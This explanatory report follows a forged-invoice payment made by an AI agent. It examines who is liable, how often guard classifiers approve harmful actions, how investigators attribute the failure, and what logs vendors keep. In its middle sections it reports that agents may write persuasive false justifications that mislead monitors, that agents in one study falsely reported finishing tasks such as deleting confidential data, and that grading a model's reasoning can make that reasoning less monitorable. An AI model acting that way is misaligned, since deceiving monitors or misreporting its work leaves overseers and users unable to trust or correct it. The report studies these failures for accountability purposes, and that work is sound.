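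Under the federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model, including its known limits, instead of undergoing an audit. In return, clients of licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers could not sue the developer over the AI's errors unless it had been reckless or worse. An accountant could well count as such a professional. The client in the payment case would then lose its claim against the model provider. It might also lose its claim against the vendor, which would leave only the accounting firm to sue. This bill also lapses on 3 January.

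Supporters of legal protection for audited safety layers argue that an auditor can judge a product better than a court, because an auditor can run thousands of test cases and compare the product with its competitors, while a court sees one failure in hindsight. They also argue that companies have a reason to pay for a strict audit if they know what will protect them from lawsuits, and that insurers can price the remaining risk. Without this protection, they say, small vendors might leave the market after one large claim.

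The main objection to full protection from claims is that it removes a vendor's reason to do better than the audit requires. Suppose a vendor expects to pay $200,000 a year in claims and could halve this by spending $80,000 on a better detector. It would buy the detector, because it would save $100,000 in claims. But if a $50,000 audit protected it from all claims, it would buy the audit and skip the detector unless the auditor insisted on it. The audit standard would then have to replace the threat of lawsuits as the incentive for safety, and nobody has yet agreed on such a standard for safety layers.

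The company also usually chooses and pays its auditor, which may make the auditor lenient. TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of a company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A certificate describes the product only as it was on the day of the test. If the vendor changes its detectors every week, a certificate from March may be weak evidence about the detectors that checked a payment in November.

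American law already protects some medical device makers from lawsuits when a regulator has reviewed their product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review before sale. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had allowed such claims for devices that had passed only a much lighter review. The full review took the agency about 1,200 hours per device on average, while the lighter one took 20. The two decisions suggest that protection from lawsuits should depend on how thorough the review was. Such protection also means that a patient whose approved device fails may have nobody to sue.

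The SAFETY Act of 2002 is more relevant to safety layers because it protects companies that sell security products. If the Department of Homeland Security approves an anti-terrorism product, the Act limits the seller's liability for an attack to the amount of insurance the department requires. This protection can extend to the seller's customers. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that it was immune because it had hired an approved security firm. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument. A deployer with a certified safety layer would have reason to try the same argument.

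In the strongest, more modest version of the proposal, the law could presume that a certified vendor took reasonable care and let the victim rebut this with evidence, such as proof that the vendor ignored reports of misses. The certificate should name the version and settings that the auditor tested. The law could also require the vendor to carry enough insurance to pay victims, so that protecting the vendor does not leave them with nothing.

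None of this would justify treating the layer's "allow" as an outside approval. An auditor who tests a layer learns how often it fails, but an "allow" on one payment means only that the layer found no listed threat. If that verdict reduced the deployer's liability, the accounting firm could buy protection against its clients' claims for $24,000 a year, and would have little reason to choose a layer that blocked many payments. Under the EU directive, neither kind of approval gives a manufacturer a defence against a claim by the owner of the photographs. Following a legal requirement excuses a manufacturer only if the requirement itself caused the defect.

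### Compensation without proof of fault or defect

Some victims will have no one to claim from, because the company has failed or because nobody can prove a defect. For such cases, the EU directive allows but does not require governments to use or create compensation schemes for particular industries, preferably without public money. These schemes are for damage from defective products, so they would not cover the stolen payment either. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for harm from robots, but the EU did not create the fund.

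The United States has run such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. It is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and they do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. A similar levy on AI agents or safety layers could repay the accounting firm's client quickly. If each year one firm in fifty lost $180,000, the annual levy would have to be $3,600 per firm, plus the cost of running the fund.

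However, the fund would also pay for losses that the firm could easily have prevented. In the earlier example, telephone calls that cost $2,000 a year saved the firm an expected $3,600. If the fund paid for every loss in full, the firm would save $2,000 by stopping the calls. It would still save money by stopping them if it had to bear a tenth of each loss, because that would add only $360 to its own expected losses. The firm would have to bear more than 55% of each loss for the calls to be worth making. A fund could instead pay the client in full and then recover the money from any firm that had skipped basic checks, but it would need records that showed which firms had skipped them.

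## Experiments on missed harms and on tracing failures

A court deciding whether a vendor was careless or its safety layer defective would want to know how often comparable layers fail. Vendors seldom publish that figure, but researchers and AI laboratories have begun to measure it. Other experiments test whether an investigator can tell from a trace which component caused a failure.

### How often safety layers approve harmful actions

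A safety layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it approves, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. A buyer needs both figures because a layer can achieve a miss rate of zero by blocking every action.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six existing systems that supervise coding agents, which write software and run commands. They used 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, in which a legitimate request can end in harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. They also built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that destroys a protected file. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking the harmless version is always a mistake.

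| System | How it checks | SABER tasks ending in harm | File-destroying tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | Fixed rules, with a language model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | A model trained to judge tool calls | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | A model that applies a written policy | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
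| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | A model with a fixed list of harms | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | Shows the agent its changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | Rules and a classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, the researchers' own system | Runs the command in isolation and checks its effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

These harm rates only approximate miss rates, because the agent sometimes avoided the harm without help. On SABER, the existing systems that check a command before it runs prevented at most about a quarter of the harm that occurred with no check. Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little.

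The twins are the most useful part for the payment case. A layer that reads only the request and the command receives the same text for both twins, so it tends to block both or neither. An ordinary forged invoice poses the same problem, since nothing in the conversation distinguishes it from a genuine one. Being stricter doesn't help much. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's approver the whole conversation but not the command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the effects. An accounting firm that only set a stricter threshold for its layer might likewise stop many genuine payments without learning which invoice was forged.

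Caper's method would be hard to use for payments, because nobody can try out a bank transfer and then undo it. It also took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, while Copilot Studio waits only one second for an answer.

### What the laboratories report about their own classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for classifiers that approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests on 52 real actions in which its coding agent went further than the user wanted, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a study with 1,053 paid testers and a set of attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes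 tests on invented harmful cases and real requests that users had approved.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Anthropic's product on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results for 253 actions.

| Test | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
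|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% | 0.4% of the 10,000 ordinary calls |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | The same 0.4% |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Anthropic: Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
| Trębacz and colleagues: invented actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests |
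| Ji and colleagues: deliberately unclear tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Miss rates for Anthropic's product range from 5.7% to 81%, largely because the tests differ. The product also approves some kinds of action without sending them to the classifier. In the independent test, the miss rate was still 70.3% among the 160 actions that did go to the classifier. A buyer can't interpret a vendor's statement that its layer "misses 7%" without knowing which actions the vendor tested.

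The individual figures have weaknesses too. The 17% rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 7% comes partly from attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic to help it improve the classifier. OpenAI's 0.9% depends on the assumption that users were right to approve those requests.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. That could matter in a lawsuit, because a vendor will find it hard to argue that a threat was too obscure to detect if its logs show that its layer identified a deletion as destructive and then treated "free up some space" as permission.

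Human reviewers may do even worse. In the study with paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would. Still, the result weakens the argument that a deployer should have asked an employee to click "approve" on every action, though not the case for telephoning the supplier, which brings in outside information.

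Other experiments help explain why safety layers fail. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers 580 scenarios, in which its guardrail corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Among stronger models, more than half of the failures were tool calls that the agent should have made but didn't. A layer that only inspects proposed calls can't catch these omissions, such as an agent's failure to look up a supplier's previous account. *StepGuard* (2026) attributes 43.6% of its guard's 307 wrongful blocks to harmless uses of sensitive tools. Payment tools are sensitive, so an accounting firm should expect many false alarms.

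The tests in the two tables involved coding agents, and none of the systems listed is a product from Lakera, Palo Alto Networks or AWS. The accounting firm could cite these results to show that misses are common, but not to prove how often its own vendor's layer misses a bad payment.

### What a single miss proves

Suppose a large company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its safety layer misses 15% of the harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On an average day, it lets through 1.5 harmful calls and blocks about 100 harmless ones.

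| | Approved | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 9,890.1 | 99.9 | 9,990 |

The layer approves 1.5 harmful calls a day, or about 548 a year. Harmful calls are rare even before the check, at one in 1,000, so only about one approved call in 6,600 is harmful. An approval therefore lowers the risk. But about 92% of the calls the layer blocks are harmless, which gives the company's staff a reason to ask for a more lenient setting.

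A single miss is therefore weak evidence about the layer's quality. At the same company, a much better layer with a 5% miss rate would still approve about 183 harmful calls a year, while a poor one with a 30% miss rate would approve about 1,095. A victim who knows only that the layer approved one harmful call can't tell which of the two it was. Testing the layer on 200 harmful calls would usually distinguish them, since the better layer would miss about 10 and the poor one about 60.

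However, while neither the vendor nor the company knows which harmful calls the layer will miss, both can work out that there will be hundreds a year. At the same rates, the layer would approve about two harmful calls a year even for an accounting firm whose agent makes 40 calls a day. In a negligence case, the parties would then argue over what each did about the misses it expected.

Choosing a setting also means choosing how many misses to accept. Anthropic uses a quick filter, then a more careful check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real actions that went too far and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, while the two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. In the example above, adding the second stage would cut wrongful blocks from about 849 a day to 40, but raise misses from about 241 a year to 620. That may be a sensible trade for a company whose agents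 edit text, but it is harder to defend when agents send money.

An average miss rate can also hide a kind of harm that the layer never catches. If 15% of the harmful calls were payments on forged invoices, a layer that missed all of them and caught everything else would have a 15% miss rate. One miss would then be much better evidence, because it would point to a gap that affects every similar payment. The firm's expert could test for that gap by running fifty similar forgeries through the layer. If the layer approved them all, the vendor would struggle to attribute the original miss to chance.

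### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the firm has a complete trace of the $180,000 payment, with dozens of model calls, tool calls and verdicts. Engineers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the responsible component and the decisive step, and several groups have tested whether language models can do it.

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of failed runs from systems in which several AI agents work together. People labelled the agent at fault and the decisive step in each run. The best results for language models were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step.

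The scores were low partly because the logs contained what each agent wrote but not the instructions and information it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that such logs were not enough to attribute the failure reliably in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failed runs with fuller records, including inputs, tool logs and the system's configuration. With these records, a language model that could search the trace named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configuration, accuracy fell to about 54% for components and 17% for steps. A firm that records only its agent's outputs would therefore lose much of the evidence it needs to trace a failure.

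Newer models still have trouble identifying the right step. In *ReCast* (2026), three models that read the trace one step at a time, including GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked it first in roughly 11% to 32% of cases on these two benchmarks. Training on failures with known causes can help. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained this way beat much larger general models by up to 18.18%.

The experts who labelled the fuller traces also sometimes disagreed about which step was decisive. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement score was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failures whose decisive error is known. But inserted errors may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

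Researchers also have to decide whom to blame when a checker misses somebody else's mistake. Chen and colleagues blame the checker if it was responsible for catching the error and the system could still have recovered. Who&When would instead blame the original mistake. Under the first rule, the safety layer in the payment case would be at fault only if its job included catching forged invoices. The firm and the vendor disagree about whether it did, and a program that followed either rule perfectly would not settle their dispute.

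### Rerunning a failure with one thing changed

*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to replace one step in a failed run, rerun the later steps, and check whether the task now succeeds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for such tests in its title.

Tracing a failure is complicated mainly because language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online shop where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step without changing the agent's action, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded.

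The researchers therefore compared every proposed correction with a placebo. A language model read a failed run and chose one step and a replacement action. The researchers restored the simulation to the moment before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. The correction's effect was the difference between the two success rates, so if the corrected version succeeded five times out of five and the placebo once, the effect was 80 percentage points. Corrections from the best of 13 models had an average effect of 51.3 points over 62 failures.

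An investigator could apply the same method to the forged invoice. Suppose the agent pays it in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns, but in only 2 of 20 when its instructions include the supplier's previous account number. Omitting the number would then raise the chance of the bad payment by 80 percentage points. This would be good evidence that the firm's setup mattered, but it could not prove what the agent would have done on the day.

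Randomness is a much greater obstacle when the failure is rare. Canale and Soulis kept only repeated failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 first attempts yielded only three repeated failures, and the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of unchanged replays of those three. If an agent makes a harmful payment once in a thousand runs, a rerun will almost always avoid it, whether or not anything was changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with randomness by repeating a step many times and comparing the spread of outcomes, and it can divide credit between steps that interact. The paper validates the method on artificial cases with known answers, and rare events would still require a very large number of reruns.

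The investigator must also recreate the circumstances of the original run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state (conditions the trace doesn't record) affect which runs researchers can reconstruct. In the simulated shop, the researchers could check that every tool returned exactly the same result as before. In a real dispute, a website may have changed, the model provider may have retired the model, and the vendor may have updated its detector. The safety layer is often easier to rerun than the agent because it makes one decision on one request, but the investigator still needs the exact request, the settings and the original version of the detector.

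### From a technical cause to a legal one

If an investigator reruns the payment with the verdict changed from "allow" to "block", and the firm's system enforces blocks, the money stays in the client's account. That shows the verdict mattered, but the client must also prove that a careful vendor's layer would have blocked the payment. To test that, the investigator could send the same request to several comparable layers, or to the version of the vendor's detector from a week earlier. If the earlier version blocked the payment, the client could reasonably suspect a careless update. If every layer approved it, the vendor would have a strong defence.

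A rerun can also identify several causes at once. In one simulated run, an agent handling a compensation claim sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed correcting the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Two others proposed looking up an order nine steps earlier, and the agent then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. Both steps affected the outcome, and the experiment cannot show which one a judge should treat as the cause. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether a correction works, which does not necessarily identify the earliest cause.

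Knowing which component failed does not establish who is responsible for it. If the rerun shows that the threshold caused the failure, an old email from the firm asking for fewer interruptions might be better evidence of who chose that threshold than more reruns would be.

In civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. An automated tool that finds the right step 30% of the time falls well short of that standard on its own. Even the 66% accuracy for components is an average over a benchmark and may not apply to this payment. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. A lawyer could still use such a tool to choose which steps a human expert should examine first.

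Knowing the outcome can also make the mistake easier to find. Canale and Soulis tested four models both as investigators, who knew that the run had failed, and as live supervisors, who did not. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, achieved an effect of 45.2 points as an investigator but only 30.6 as a supervisor on the same runs. The other three showed no clear difference. A judge should therefore be cautious when an expert who already knows what went wrong testifies that the safety layer could easily have spotted it.

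### Whether a model's written reasoning is evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace may include it. In the payment case, it might read, "The invoice is overdue and I have verified the supplier's account, so I will pay it." The text may not describe what actually led to the payment, even though it looks like a witness statement.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its classifier because the agent could write a persuasive but false justification for a dangerous action. When Anthropic tested a version that included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier performed worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The agent's explanations could mislead an investigator in the same way.

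Agents' reports about finished work can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers interact with AI agents for two weeks in a live test environment. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. In one type of false report, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. These reports to users differ from reasoning written before an action, but a trace may contain both, and a lawyer might be tempted to quote either.

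Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected people's ability to monitor those models through their reasoning. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added. A party that relies on a model's reasoning in court might therefore have to ask the provider how it trained the model, which the provider may not want to disclose.

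Written reasoning is still worth keeping, mainly because it shows an investigator where to look. If the agent wrote that it had verified the supplier's account, the trace should contain a tool call that looked up the account. If there is no such call, the agent skipped the check and its claim is false. If the call is there and returned the fraudster's account number, somebody may have altered the firm's supplier records before the invoice arrived.

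## What deployed systems record about actions and users

If the agent wrote that it had verified the supplier's account, an investigator can check this only if somebody recorded the lookup. In the payment case, the accounting firm, the model provider, the guardrail vendor, the bank and the firm's login system keep different records and delete them at different times.

### What an investigator needs

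In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation investigation and treat an incident as a chain of causes. Some are system factors, such as the model's training, its standing instructions, or the code that connects it to its tools. Others are contextual, such as an unclear task or a misleading document. The last cause is usually a "cognitive error", a visible mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They use the term without implying that the agent has a mind.

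The forged invoice is a contextual factor. If the firm never gave its agent access to past payments, that is a system factor. If the agent looked up the old account number but missed that the invoice gave a different one, that is a cognitive error. The payment looks the same either way, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs covering the inputs and outputs of every component, including guardrails, with times and identifiers. They also want documentation of the system, including its version, settings and a log of recent changes, and information about each tool, such as how the agent got access to it and its state before and after the agent used it. For a payment tool, that would include the supplier's stored bank details, which would show whether somebody had altered them before the invoice arrived.

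One proposal would put redacted logs in incident reports and keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. It also suggests keeping logs longer when agents help with financial decisions or can buy things, even if nothing has gone wrong. Longer retention would suit an agent that pays invoices, for example.

All of this is a proposal, and nearly a year later *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still described incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) is stricter about evidence and argues that records the infrastructure captured at the time should replace agents' own accounts as the sole source of truth. That is right for establishing whether a lookup took place, but as a general rule it works only if the infrastructure captured everything, which it often doesn't.

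### Who holds which record, and for how long

If the genuine supplier complains 42 days after the payment, the firm's trace may already be gone. Datadog, a monitoring service, keeps the indexed steps of a trace for 15 or 30 days, depending on the customer's plan. MintMCP's gateway keeps full request logs for seven days by default, though enterprise customers can change this period (*Data Retention and Permissions*). Cisco's *AI Guardrails Logs* describes the product's logs as a snapshot of the past 24 hours.

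The model provider may not keep its copy much longer. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A request to pay overdue invoices probably wouldn't look like a violation, so the 30-day default would likely apply.

Login records can be just as short-lived. Microsoft's login service, Entra, keeps sign-in records for 30 days on its paid plans and seven days on its free one. By contrast, American banks must generally keep records of wire transfers of $3,000 or more for five years.

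| Holder | What it would hold about the payment | How long | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The instruction, model calls, tool calls and verdicts received | 15 or 30 days in Datadog, unless exported | The firm, and the client through a court |
| Model provider | The model's inputs and outputs | 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025, or nothing under zero retention | Mainly the provider, and others through a court |
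| Guardrail vendor | The request, the detectors' results and the reply | Subscription plus three months at Check Point | The firm through its dashboard, and others through a court |
| Bank | Both account numbers, the amount, the time and the login used | Five years for an American wire transfer of this size | The firm as account holder, the police and the courts |
| Identity system | Who signed in, and when | 30 days on Entra's paid plans | The firm's administrators, and others through a court |

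On day 42, the bank could still show where the $180,000 went, and Check Point could probably still show its verdict. But the firm might have lost the employee's instruction and the sign-in record linking the session to the employee. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, but this can't recover records that expired before anybody noticed the fraud.

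### The fields that connect the records

Even complete records are of limited use if nobody can match them. An agent that pays thirty invoices in a minute produces thirty tool calls, thirty verdicts and thirty bank transfers, and the investigator has to work out which call, verdict and transfer belong together.

| Field | What it connects | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | All the steps of one run | The order of events, except by comparing clocks |
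| Agent identity and version | The action and the agent's configuration | Which agent acted, and under which instructions |
| User identity | The action and a person | Whose authority the agent used |
| Policy version | The verdict and the rules in force | Whether the vendor or the firm has changed the rules since |
| Threshold | The detector's score and the verdict | Whether the layer worked as configured |
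| Hash of the checked content | The verdict and the exact request | Proof that the layer checked the payment that the agent then made |

A risk score means little without the threshold for blocking. Suppose the vendor's log shows that a detector gave the payment a score of 0.62 and the layer approved it. If the firm had set the layer to block at 0.8, the layer worked as configured. If the firm had set it to block at 0.5, something in the layer failed.

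A hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, can also reveal whether an action changed after the layer approved it. Suppose the layer approves a payment to the real supplier, and a fault or an attacker then changes the account number before the payment tool runs. The log shows an approval and the bank's records show a payment a second later, so the vendor appears to have approved a payment to the wrong account. If the layer and the payment tool had each recorded a hash of the payment's details, the two hashes would differ.

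Comparing hashes works only if both sides compute them from identical text. Even one extra space produces a different hash. If the vendor masks account numbers by replacing them with a label before hashing, its hash won't match one the firm computes from the original text.

### What the common formats ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes shared formats for software records, so that tools from different companies can read them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the record of an agent being started to name the operation and the provider. The record should also include the agent's identifier and version and a conversation identifier, when available. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that answered, which would help show whether the provider had switched versions.

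None of the required or recommended fields for this step identifies the user or records a safety layer's verdict. Recording the messages themselves is opt-in. A firm that accepts the defaults would know that its agent ran, on which model and at what length, but not what the employee asked it to do. Chen and colleagues found in experiments that attributing a failure is much less accurate without such inputs.

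OpenTelemetry labels the format "Development", so it may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* says the project has moved the AI fields to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI traffic, reports that this repository has the same status.

Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* is a more specific format for safety layers. It lists fifteen fields for each check, including the policy version, the layer's version, the reason for the decision and a hash of the content "for forensic correlation". Only the decision and the type of content or action checked are compulsory. A record containing only "allow" and "tool call" would therefore be valid, but an investigator could learn almost nothing from it.

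Microsoft's instructions for developers make it easier to match each check to the step it protects, because they place the check's record under that step. They require details of the agent but make details of the user optional, and Microsoft's software records the checked content only if the developer turns that on. Any risk score goes in a separate record, which Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes. Neither format has a field for the threshold, so an investigator would have to find it in an old copy of the policy.

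Some projects are trying to record why a safety layer allowed an action. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* is a proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers. It would record which rule decided the outcome and mark decisions that came from built-in fallback behaviour. These records could show whether a payment went through because a rule permitted it or because no rule applied.

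Default settings differ as much as formats do. NVIDIA's *Observability for NeMo Guardrails* warns that guardrail configurations produce no traces until the deployer turns tracing on. Cloudflare's *Logging* says the company's gateway logs requests by default and includes guardrail checks when guardrails are on. If a deployer tells a court that its product "supports logging", the court should ask what the logging settings were.

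### The logs of two safety layers

Check Point's logs clearly show what its layer did. According to Check Point's *AI Guardrails Dashboard*, each entry contains the screened content, the checks the layer ran, its exact reply, and the project's mode at the time. An investigator could see whether a reply of "flagged: false" came from a layer in Detect mode. Each reply also includes an identifier, which a firm can store and later use to open the matching entry directly.

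The log entry may lack details that matter for this payment. Check Point masks the international bank account numbers it detects before storing the text, so nobody can recover them from the log. If an administrator turns off prompt logging, the log keeps the detectors' results but not the text. The product also does not display the name of the person behind a prompt, so the firm has to supply it from its own records.

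Approvals can leave a less detailed record than blocks. Check Point's *Get guard logs* describes a beta log-retrieval service, available to select organisations, that omits detectors which found nothing. An investigator would want those results after a wrongful approval. Enterprise customers can instead export their logs automatically to their own storage, with the full breakdown of results, but the firm would have to set this up before the fraud.

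Palo Alto Networks records more about who was involved. Its *AI Runtime Security API* lists fields for the user's name, the agent, the tool, the verdict, the resulting action, and a transaction number that the customer supplies. One field marks threats that the layer detected after its time limit, which would distinguish a late detection from a missed threat. The list includes the security policy and profile but has no field for a policy version, a threshold or a content hash.

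The scan record includes the user's name only if somebody provides it. One Palo Alto Networks integration requires only a security profile and a prompt for a scan, and treats the user, session and transaction number as optional. cdot65's *runtime scan-logs*, the manual for an independent tool that queries these logs, gives 30 days as the longest period a query can cover. On day 42, the firm may therefore need a copy from somewhere else.

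### Zero retention

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs unless the law requires it. An accounting firm has good reason to want this because its prompts are full of clients' financial details. But the firm's own log is then the only full record of what the model received. If the firm also kept its monitoring software's default settings, there may be no full record.

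Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, but argue that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some incidents, such as deliberate misuse. Such rules would help little in the payment case, where nobody at the firm misused anything.

A court can order a company to keep records, but it can't recover records that were never stored. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*' copyright suit, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, meaning those whose conversations it does not store.

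### Whether somebody changed the log

The firm controls its own trace, and after losing $180,000 of a client's money it has a motive to edit it. Tamper-evident logging makes later changes visible. In the simplest version, the software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

hash of record 40 = H(record 40, hash of record 39)

If somebody changes record 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at record 40.

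A person with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain after changing an entry. To prevent this, the firm has to regularly deposit the latest hash with somebody it doesn't control, or have a separate system sign it. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, can produce a signed summary every hour that links to the one before. If the firm sends the latest hash to an outside auditor at 3 p.m., it can't secretly change the 2 p.m. entries afterward.

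None of this shows that the original entries were true or complete. A log can preserve a false statement by the agent, and it can't reveal a tool call the software never recorded. Comparing records from different companies is often a better test. If the firm's trace shows an "allow" but the vendor's log shows no reply to that request, either one of the records is wrong or the firm's system treated a late answer as an approval.

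### Naming the person behind an action

Many agents log in with a shared service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If twenty employees use the payment agent and it logs in to the bank through one account, the bank sees the same name for every payment. The firm can tell who ordered a payment only if its own trace links the conversation to a person.

If an agent pays with an employee's own login, the bank's record names the employee and doesn't show that software made the payment. An employee accused of sending the money personally would need other evidence that they hadn't.

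A delegated credential avoids both problems by naming both the person and the agent. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a standard for exchanging login tokens. It allows a token to contain a "subject", the person whose authority is in use, and an "actor", the party using it. For the forged invoice, the subject would be the employee and the actor would be the payment agent.

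The standard also lets a token record a chain of agents. If the payment agent hands the job to a second agent, the new token names the second agent as the current actor and can list the first as an earlier actor. In deciding whether to allow the payment, the bank may consider the current actor but not earlier ones. An investigator could still use the full list to retrace the handovers, provided each service kept it.

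Work on adapting these methods to AI agents is at an early stage. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 would let a user consent to a particular agent by name, but anyone can submit a draft, and it is not a standard. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, in which it asked the public how companies could tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation and keep logs that nobody can alter.

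The limits on a delegation can be as useful to an investigator as the names. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that a user's permission to an agent should be revocable and limited in scope, and that the agent should represent the user without taking over the account. They mainly ask whether platforms must give agents access, and would protect that access only for agents that meet conditions such as auditability.

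The same conditions would help in the payment case. If the employee had authorized the agent to make payments of up to $10,000, the $180,000 payment would have exceeded its authority, and the investigator would ask why the payment tool accepted it. If the employee had withdrawn permission the day before the payment, the case against the employee would be even weaker.

### Whose authority, and who had control

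A correct name in the trace proves whose authority the agent used, but not that this person chose the payee, saw the account number, set the threshold or could have stopped the payment. The only person named may be the employee who asked for overdue invoices to be paid, even though none of this is true of them.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found a similar mismatch in workplaces. They interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Doctors treated the software's output as advice and made the final decision themselves, but in management, the software's schedules and recommendations became the expected course of action.

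The finance workers were in the most awkward position because they had to explain to customers why software had approved or refused their loans. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes one who described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" and another who said the system left staff "in the dark". Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes they no longer decide.

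Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers chose the three fields for contrast. They interviewed only workers, not the managers who had bought the systems. All the workers who had to explain the software's decisions were in finance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. But SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, published in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026, which found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

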